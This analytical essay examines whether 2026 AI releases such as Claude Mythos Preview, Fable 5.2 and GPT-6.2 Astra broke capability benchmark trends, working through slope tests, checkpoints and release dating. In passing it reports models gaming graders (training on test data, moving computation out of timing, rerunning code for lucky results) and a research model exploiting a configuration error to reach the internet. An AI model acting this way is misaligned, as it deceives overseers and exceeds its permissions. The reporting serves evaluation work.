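*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly an acceleration could be detected in simulated benchmark scores. Its method fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the later slope was more than a set multiple of the earlier one. With realistic noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection time depended much more on the noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection about four times slower, but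 a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a doubling.

This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). A reader who thought an acceleration 20% likely beforehand would then think it about 40% likely. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. On the real data, the method estimated the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, just below the twofold threshold, so it would not have raised an alarm for the best-known break in the series.

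## Looking for evidence between public releases

All the methods so far date a gain by the day a company released the model. Two scores and two dates can't show when the gain happened between releases. If a model scores 140 on the ECI and its successor scores 154 a year later, at least three histories of that year fit the scores.

| Month | Steady climb | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
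| 0 | 140.0 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 143.5 | 151 | 141 |
| 6 | 147.0 | 152 | 142 |
| 9 | 150.5 | 153 | 143 |
| 12 | 154.0 | 154 | 154 |

If the climb was steady, we should expect another 14 points next year, but if either jump happened, the ordinary pace would add only 4.

Testing one unreleased version at month 6 would help a lot, because the three histories are 5 points apart by then and the error on a recent model's score is usually 2 or 3 points. Most real steps are too small for such a test to help. GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above the previous record, and with a step of that size the histories would differ by less than a point halfway through.

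### Testing unfinished models

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, called snapshots or checkpoints. Results from the same tests on a series of dated snapshots would directly show the path between two releases, but companies publish very few of them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic took snapshots throughout training, but the model's *System Card* (2026), which is typical, reports nearly all its results from the final one.

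Outside testers sometimes see more than one checkpoint of a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same simulated computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed 3 of 10 runs and the newer one completed 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new release.

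Ten runs is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would do this much better by luck about one time in six. But it also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real.

Confusing the two checkpoints caused a public disagreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs on the first network, the same as the early Mythos Preview checkpoint, and some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at exploiting flaws. Anyone judging whether Mythos Preview broke the trend therefore has to say which version they mean.

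Scores from snapshots of a single training run rise far faster than the field's, because the model goes from no ability to its final ability within months. A half-trained model may also be worse than the one the company already sells. To estimate the underlying trend, an analyst needs the best score on each date among all the developer's models, including older ones.

The test settings must also stay the same. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately when they can process more text per attempt, so a larger allowance alone could make a later checkpoint look like a jump.

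### Which date to use

A model has several possible dates. Employees at Anthropic began using the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Either date can be reasonable, as long as the analyst uses the same kind of date for every model. If the lag is the time between first internal use and release, then

release gap = gap between first internal uses + new model's lag − old model's lag.

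If two models have the same lag between first internal use and public announcement, the time between their announcements equals the time between their first internal uses. Measuring from one model's announcement to the next model's first internal use makes the gap too short by one lag. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, on 5 February. It announced Mythos Preview 61 days after that release, but first used it internally only 19 days after. Dividing the same gain by 19 days instead of 61 makes progress look 3.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff presumably used Opus 4.6 before its release as well, so the gap between the two models' first internal uses was longer than 19 days.

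Using 24 February would also pair the date with the wrong score, because the published results come from the final snapshot and staff received an early version in February.

Dating models by announcement can make progress look too sudden, as with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI first demonstrated o3 publicly on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. By Epoch AI's dates, the previous record holder, o1, had come out only three days before the demonstration. Using the December date would make o3's 4.4-point lead over o1 appear to have taken three days. Measured between releases, it took four months. The ECI score also belongs to the April version, because that is the one outsiders could test.

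The December announcement was still useful evidence that progress had not stopped. Lovely pointed out soon afterwards, in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that several newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown around the time OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. The o3 score was OpenAI's own result for a model nobody could buy, so a cautious reader might have noted it without adding it to the record line.

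Release dates are the only practical choice for a long series, because companies have rarely published internal-use dates for older models. But a change in the lag before release can look like a change of pace. If companies go from testing each model for one month before release to testing for three, a year of progress appears to take fourteen months, and the measured pace drops by about 14% even though development hasn't slowed.

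### Training compute and the causes of a gain

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, gives some independent evidence about the cause of an apparent jump. Suppose it usually grows fourfold a year, and a new model used sixteen times as much as one released a year before. That is two years of ordinary growth, so a larger improvement than usual would not be surprising. If the new model had used only the usual fourfold increase, a new technique or a measurement error would be a more likely cause of the jump.

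In practice, compute is weak evidence. Companies rarely publish how much they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. More compute also doesn't guarantee a higher score. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model at launch, but it scored lower than the older o1.

Knowing the cause of a gain would help more, because it suggests what should happen next. A single discovery would probably produce a level jump. If AI systems had started to speed up research, a slope change would be more likely. Developers are best placed to know the cause, but they also have a stake in the answer.

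Anthropic's index bent upwards in the period before Mythos Preview, and the company acknowledged that the slope alone did not explain why. It credited human research. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the part it could least support in public, because the details were commercially and scientifically sensitive. Some external reviewers received more information.

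The company also surveyed technical staff, who on average thought the new model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, roughly fortyfold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures mean that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times. The help Mythos Preview gives its developers can only show up in later models.

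This account should be treated with some caution. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and judged that its section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that a staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. The Mythos Preview document also relied on staff opinion, including a survey of 18 people. However, Anthropic checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. A company trying to impress investors would have little reason to publish that finding.

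By November, METR had reported that Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the company's pace of AI progress, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article, which adds that many uncertainties remain. The April account could still be right, since it covers an earlier period. If METR's estimate is right, the next releases should rise above the old trend by a growing amount, not a constant one.

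Some developers' accounts are too vague to help a reader tell a level jump from a slope change. OpenAI, for example, attributed GPT-6 Astra to years of research and bold choices in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which covers most of what an AI company does.

### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work or its releases several times in 2026. In August it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of safety risks in the forthcoming Astra, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). It suspended training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

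OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Withholding a model and halting work both leave the record line flat for longer, but they affect the next release differently. The table assumes a pace of 14 points a year and planned releases after three and six months.

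| Case | Step at three months | Step at six months | Position at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases both models | 3.5 | 3.5 | On the old trend |
| Developer withholds the first model but keeps working | none | 7.0 | On the old trend |
| Developer halts all work for three months, then resumes | none | 3.5 | 3.5 points below |

If a developer withheld a model, its next release is an unusually large step and brings the record back to the trend. If development halted instead, the next release is a smaller step than the length of the gap would predict, and the record stays below the old trend unless the developer catches up.

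The actual pauses were too short to show up in the trend. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points and two weeks is about 0.5. OpenAI would have had to stop everything for about two months to fall below the trend by twice the usual scatter, and these pauses were only partial. The September pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models, while other staff worked on security.

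GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Those are problems of behaviour rather than raw ability, so the model may well have been more capable than GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and by 6.2% on GDPval v2, a test of office work. Those gains cover the whole period since September. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't say how much of the improvement already existed when OpenAI cancelled that model.

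Sometimes the public learns of an unreleased model through work it produced. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an important problem in the theory of quantum computing, and credited an unreleased Anthropic model running inside the startup's own software. Denar.mk reports that Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Claude Fable 5.2, which it released the same day.

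Such results, if correct, show that a certain ability existed by a certain date. They set a lower limit on what the developer has, but only in mathematics, and they cannot be converted into an ECI score. The public also sees the successful attempts without knowing how many failed, how much computing they took or how much the people and software around the model contributed. Adding an unreleased model to the trend on this evidence would mean comparing its best work with the average performance of the others.

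### When a smooth record hides a jump

A smooth record can also mislead, because the technology behind it may have improved in jumps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that researchers' incentives can produce a smooth record even when the advances are large. Academic researchers get credit for beating the best published score, so they may stop improving a system once they have passed it.

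Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a steady range during training. He considers it a relatively large advance, because removing it from current image models would make them much worse, even if researchers adjusted everything else to compensate. But when it was introduced in 2015, the best error rate on ImageNet, the leading test of image recognition, fell only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

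The improvement is only 0.03 even in log-odds, which allow for gains shrinking as a test nears saturation, so the shape of the scale doesn't explain why it is so small. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels may have left less room for improvement than the error rate suggests, but probably still enough for a large advance to produce a bigger gain. The jump was much easier to see in training speed than in the record, as the same paper reported that batch normalisation matched an existing network's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps.

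Greenblatt himself gives ResNet as a counterexample. This network design made much deeper networks trainable and beat the previous ImageNet record by a wide margin. He also offers other explanations for smooth progress. For instance, if hundreds of people each find small improvements, progress really is smooth because lucky and unlucky months average out.

The incentive is weaker for companies that compete on releases. An academic paper needs a new record, but customers choose between models by ability and price, so a company can profit from every extra point. A company also reports dozens of benchmarks, so it has no single score at which to stop. OpenAI's two large steps, o1-mini and o1, were not narrow wins.

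The evidence from the smaller steps is less clear. If companies stopped just past the record, the size of a step would not depend on how long the gap was. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by 2.0 points after 104 days, and o3 raised it by 2.4 points after 16 days. This pattern would follow from Greenblatt's argument, but ordinary scatter could also produce it.

A company can also use an advance to make its models cheaper instead of better, and the advance is then hidden in the record much as batch normalisation was. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam while costing less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is less than 0.5% behind Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. A reader can find this kind of jump by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score, but a company can also cut prices by accepting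 a smaller profit. The number of tokens a model uses is therefore a better guide than price. On GDPval v2, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor.

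## Working through the 2026 cases, from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, and gains above its previous trend. Later releases have made it possible to check those claims.

### The models around Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, but it has scores for the Anthropic models released before and after it. The last column compares each one with Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models.

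| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from the trend line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Opus 4.6 was not the best model available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and it scored 158.6, which is 3.6 points above Opus 4.6 and equal to about three months of progress at the usual pace. Any step measured from Opus 4.6 therefore includes some catching up with OpenAI.

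Anthropic's customers saw the jump in June. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general release, scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. At 14 points a year, that gain would take about four months. But the Opus models had been well below the trend line, and Fable 5 was only half a point above it. Anthropic's staff had used a Mythos-class model since February, so the 12-day gap reflects the company's release schedule, not its pace of work.

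If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, it would have scored roughly 162.5 on the public index. The trend line was at 159.5 on 7 April, so that score would have been 3 points above it, or about two and a half months early. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on that date reached 164.1, so Mythos Preview would have been a strong model but not clearly a trend break.

### The scores in the system card

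Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview and its predecessors six automated tasks in AI research and engineering.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language-model training (average) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot (best score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
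| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal test suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and did worse on three of the six tasks. Mythos Preview followed 61 days later and improved on all of them. This favours a real jump, but the evidence is weaker on two of the tasks. On the first task, Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental version of the software around the model, more than Mythos Preview's 399× with the standard version. On language-model training, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 1.5-fold, smaller than the 2.1-fold gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

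Anthropic also caught Mythos Preview cheating on these tasks in ways the company had not seen before. In the training task, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic removed such runs, and staff checked every top-scoring run by hand. Because recent models beat nearly all the human baselines on these tasks, the company did not use the results to decide whether AI was accelerating its research.

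### Anthropic's slope test

The AECI was Anthropic's main evidence that its trend had bent. The calculation covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests link the public results to the internal ones.

For the slope test, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and kept only those that raised the company's record. It picked one of these as the breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and calculated

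slope ratio = later slope ÷ earlier slope.

Anthropic did this using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. With the break at Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.86.

The results differ so much because the later line rests on two or three models. Suppose that the pace never changed and Mythos Preview alone was above the old line. Anthropic put it 5.8 points above, or about four and a half months early. If the later line runs through only two models,

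later slope = old pace + jump ÷ time since the breakpoint.

The next table applies this to the actual release dates, assuming Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the old line. The three-model row uses an ordinary least-squares fit.

| Breakpoint | Models on the later line | Period covered | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 61 days | 50 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3 | 134 days | 31 | 2.0 |

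A single jump with no change of pace therefore produces ratios of 3.2 and 2.0, much like the pattern Anthropic found. A later breakpoint puts the same jump into a shorter period, so the slope looks steeper. A ratio of 4.28 is very weak evidence of the pace to expect afterwards.

Anthropic knew that its test could exaggerate the effect of a new model, so it ran two checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed much. It also recalculated the whole index as of each earlier release date, using the data available then. If every new model had looked like a trend break on its release date, the bend at Mythos Preview would not have been unusual. Anthropic published no figures from this second check, so readers can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview was. It did acknowledge that the size of the bend varied considerably depending on the data and method.

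The error bars on Mythos Preview's score were also wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts. Anthropic treated its slope test as a way to rule out such acceleration. If progress had not sped up, AI could not have sped it up, but if the trend bent upward, the cause would need a separate investigation.

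That investigation included the interviews with researchers, the staff survey and the follow-up of early claims about the model's achievements. But Anthropic placed most weight on everyday experience with the model, and published examples of its failures. In one, a user asked for a tutorial and found four errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic admitted that its judgement was hard for outsiders to check, because the model did very well on any task precise enough to serve as a test.

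One result suggests the opposite. External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same work on a simplified version of the problem. They warned that the problem was unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick feedback.

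### What the next models showed

If Mythos Preview was a level jump, later models should have stayed about as far above the old line as it was, but if the pace of progress had increased, they should have pulled further away.

Opus 4.7, the next release, came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about 1 point above the old trend line on the AECI. The slope test would leave it out because it belonged to a less capable class of model and did not raise Anthropic's record. Someone who followed only the models on general sale in April would have seen no break.

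The summer models are more useful for this comparison. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out at the start of September, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. The gain of 2.5 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 took 84 days, and the table compares it with the gain each pace would have produced in that time.

| Pace | Points a year | Expected gain in 84 days |
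|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 15.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.86 times the old pace | 29 | 6.7 |
| 4.28 times the old pace | 67 | 15.5 |
| Actual gain | | 2.5 |

The actual gain was slightly less than the old pace predicts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards once, without lasting acceleration. The result is clear evidence against the 4.28 ratio but weaker evidence against 1.86. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, and a score near the top would have made the gain well over 6.7 points. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, as we would expect if the benchmark collection has too few hard tests.

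The two indices also rank these models differently. On the AECI, Opus 5 is 1.3 points above Mythos 5, but on the public ECI it is 0.9 points below Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. When it launched Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Differences this small depend on which tests the index includes, so they can't show whether progress paused between June and July.

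CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, shows less progress than the AECI. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and somewhat better than Mythos 5. In an earlier version of the test, Mythos 5 scored somewhat below Mythos Preview. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that models improved steadily on Mythos Preview at this kind of work.

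METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was more mixed. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought this was consistent with above-trend gains in some skills that matter for AI research, but also that Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument, where judgement matters more. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity, which would strengthen the company's case that AI had not doubled its pace in the spring.

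However, Anthropic's account of the summer weakens its own rule-out argument. The company said internal use of AI had been a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed because good ideas were getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal without changing the slope of the trend.

### The jump in cybersecurity

The case for a trend break at Mythos Preview is strongest in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, the model was about seven months ahead of trend, compared with four and a half months on Anthropic's broader index. A model can be far ahead in one field and only a little ahead overall, so a jump on a specialised index should not be read as a jump in general capability.

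The system card reports results on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from a description of each one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 0.88 in log-odds. The card also reports that Mythos Preview solved every problem on every attempt in Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems, so that test can no longer measure progress.

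In another test, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of Firefox crashes and five attempts per group to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessors, but almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. The 250 attempts were therefore far from independent, since finding one useful bug could decide many of them. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview was still well ahead. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview could use four different bugs to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

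The UK AI Security Institute's tests also show a large step, although some of it came between two checkpoints of the same model. According to the system card, simulated networks like the institute's lack many features of real ones, such as defensive software, and Mythos Preview failed on one that simulated industrial equipment.

Anthropic's next large step in this field came with Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. This gain of 8.3 percentage points reduced the number of missed flaws from about 342 to 190, a step of 0.68 in log-odds.

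Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got roughly double the results from Mythos 5.2 that it got from Mythos 5.1 when searching for bugs. Each search had left fewer and subtler bugs for the next, so the doubling may understate the improvement. But the comparison comes from a partner's statement in a product launch, and the searches probably did not cover exactly the same code. Mythos 5.1 may also have been a weaker baseline than Opus 5.5. None of these results show how far Mythos 5.2 was ahead of trend, because nobody has published a series of earlier scores for the same tests.

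### Claude Fable 5.2 and the new slope

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. The model also generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, at a lower price.

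Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks most people would hardly notice the improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he argues that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. The item-response model would predict this, because both models already succeed on easy tasks nearly 100% of the time. Whether users notice a jump therefore depends on how hard their work is.

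In September, Anthropic called Mythos Preview a one-time jump. In November, it wrote in the new system card that a change of slope now fitted its scores better, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The estimated slope ratio was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.2's gain over Mythos 5.1 as almost five points. The two models came out 69 days apart. In that time, the old pace of 15.7 points a year would add 3.0 points, and 1.88 times that pace would add 5.6. The gain is closer to the faster pace, but the two predictions differ by only 2.6 points, well within the error on a single score. Anthropic changed its interpretation after only a few more models, so another few could change it again.

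He also suggests that five points roughly double the chance of success at a task. More accurately, they raise the *odds*, since a 60% chance can't double. Under the ECI's formula, a five-point gain multiplies the odds by e^(5α), where α is the benchmark's slope. For the two slopes Epoch AI gives as examples, 0.08 and 0.21, the factors are 1.5 and 2.9.

### How sure is the slope ratio?

The ratio matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, and the ratio was 2 or more in 32 of them. Mowshowitz argues that the company therefore could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

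His conclusion is reasonable, but the 32 results don't mean there is a 32% chance that the pace has doubled. Anthropic explained in its September description of the index that each recalculation uses a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the November figures come from the same method, they show how much the ratio depends on the choice of benchmarks. They don't account for the scatter of individual models around the line or for the choice of breakpoint, which made the ratio vary between 1.86 and 4.3 in April.

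Even for the choice of benchmarks, the interval is probably too narrow. Two random selections of 80% of a list share most of their members, so their results are bound to be similar. For a simple average, if each selection contains a fraction f of the benchmarks, without repeats,

spread of the selections = true sampling error × √((1 − f) / f).

With f = 0.8, the spread is half of the true error. If the slope ratio behaves like an average, its interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Mowshowitz believes from experience that such scores are usually much more accurate than their error bars imply. That may be true when two models take the same tests, but it does not help decide which tests belong in the index.

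METR separately estimated how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives the figure as about 1.9 times, with a possible range up to 3. Its agreement with Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.88 is partly a coincidence. The slope ratio compares the recent pace with the earlier one, whatever the cause, while METR compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. METR was also assessing a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2.

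METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay below its threshold, but he offers no direct evidence. Whatever the reason, a trend based on released models would understate the capability Anthropic had in-house.

A day after the launch, Anthropic went further in an update to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy covers acceleration that the company observes *or expects*, and this statement is a forecast, not a measurement. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks generously in such filings. Still, Anthropic had judged in April that the threshold was not met, so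 its view of its future pace had clearly changed.

### The public index in November

Epoch AI's public index gives a broader view because it includes every major developer. The record was 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 162.5 with Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September and later 169. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 174.

At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from its June level to about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above that, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Much of that lead had built up before November, as GPT-6 Astra's revised score was already 3.7 points above the trend. Measured from Astra's score, Fable 5.2 was only about two months early.

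A summer without a new record also made the later steps look larger. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Opus 5, but both were about 2 points below the line and neither beat Fable 5. The record did not move for 86 days, then rose by 11.5 points in a little over two months. An observer could have suspected a stall in August and an explosion in November.

Whether 174 is outside the normal range depends on the range used. The strict threshold for a series of twelve records was about 3 points above the line, and all three recent models exceed it. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record is wider. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both almost exactly at its upper limit, which was 173.9 on the day Fable 5.2 came out and 174.3 when Astra followed eight days later.

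The scores and the line also come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI fitted the line to data from 1 September, before it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 2 points. If the revision also raised other recent models' scores by about 2 points, Fable 5.2 would be about 4 points above the line instead of 6. A new fit to the November data would settle this, and would probably produce a steeper line.

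GPT-6.2 Astra's score weakens the objection that Fable 5.2 was only one data point. Astra comes from a different company, so a lucky result at Anthropic can't explain both scores, though a shared cause could, such as new benchmarks that happen to suit the latest models. The next table uses the November scores to compare the lead over the old line with two explanations. The first is a one-off jump during the summer, set at the average of the three leads, and the second is a doubling of the pace to 28 points a year when Fable 5 came out in June.

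| Model | Score | Old trend line | Actual lead | Lead after a one-off jump | Lead if the pace doubled in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 169 | 165.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 174 | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 174 | 168.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

Doubling the pace fits slightly better, but both explanations come within about 1.5 points of every score, and models usually vary by about 1.2 points. Choosing the start date after seeing the scores also helps the doubling fit. At its original score of 167, GPT-6 Astra would lead by only 1.7 points, which makes a single jump in the autumn more plausible.

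The two explanations differ by enough to test in early 2027. By 9 February, the trend would be at about 177 after a one-off jump and about 181 if the pace has doubled. If the three models were just strong for their dates and the old trend still holds, it would be at about 171.5 by then and would not reach 174 until mid-April. The record might therefore not rise for months, which many observers would probably call a slowdown.

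## What apparent jumps show about sudden AI progress

A large step at a release can suggest that AI advances in leaps, and that the most dangerous advances will therefore come without warning. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders saw a leap in ability when a company released a model.
2. When outsiders see a leap, the underlying trend has leapt.
3. Therefore AI advances in leaps.

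The first premise is usually true, but the second fails whenever the release gap explains the step. Steady and sudden progress both produce steps in the record line, so a step alone is not evidence for either. For example, Claude Fable 5's step over Opus 4.8 was due in large part to Anthropic's release schedule. The second premise holds up better for o1-mini and o1, because the earlier pace can't explain their gains.

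One real break doesn't establish that AI progress generally comes in jumps. The records that followed o1-mini stayed close to a single line until the models of autumn 2026 rose above it. In Grace's historical survey, only a minority of technologies had a large jump, even though the researchers looked for trends likely to contain one.

Sparse releases may explain only part of the apparent jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten accepted that a graph drawn inside DeepMind would have shown continuous improvement, while the public saw an instant leap. Adding the private versions to the public record would turn that leap into a slope, but the slope could still be much steeper than the earlier progress of Go programs.

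Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, disagree about what AlphaGo shows. Yudkowsky counts it as evidence that AI can break trends abruptly. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano argued that people overestimate the jump, and that rapid progress was possible because so little money had gone into Go before. If he is right, AlphaGo is a poor guide to fields where several large companies already spend heavily.

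### Does a smooth record mean a smooth future?

A run of ordinary records is also weak evidence that jumps are rare. If each new record has the same chance p of being a real jump, the chance of seeing no jumps in twelve records is (1 − p)¹², which is still 5% when p is 22%. Twelve ordinary records therefore can't rule out a jump at roughly every fifth record. Researchers can also have incentives to hide jumps behind small, regular improvements.

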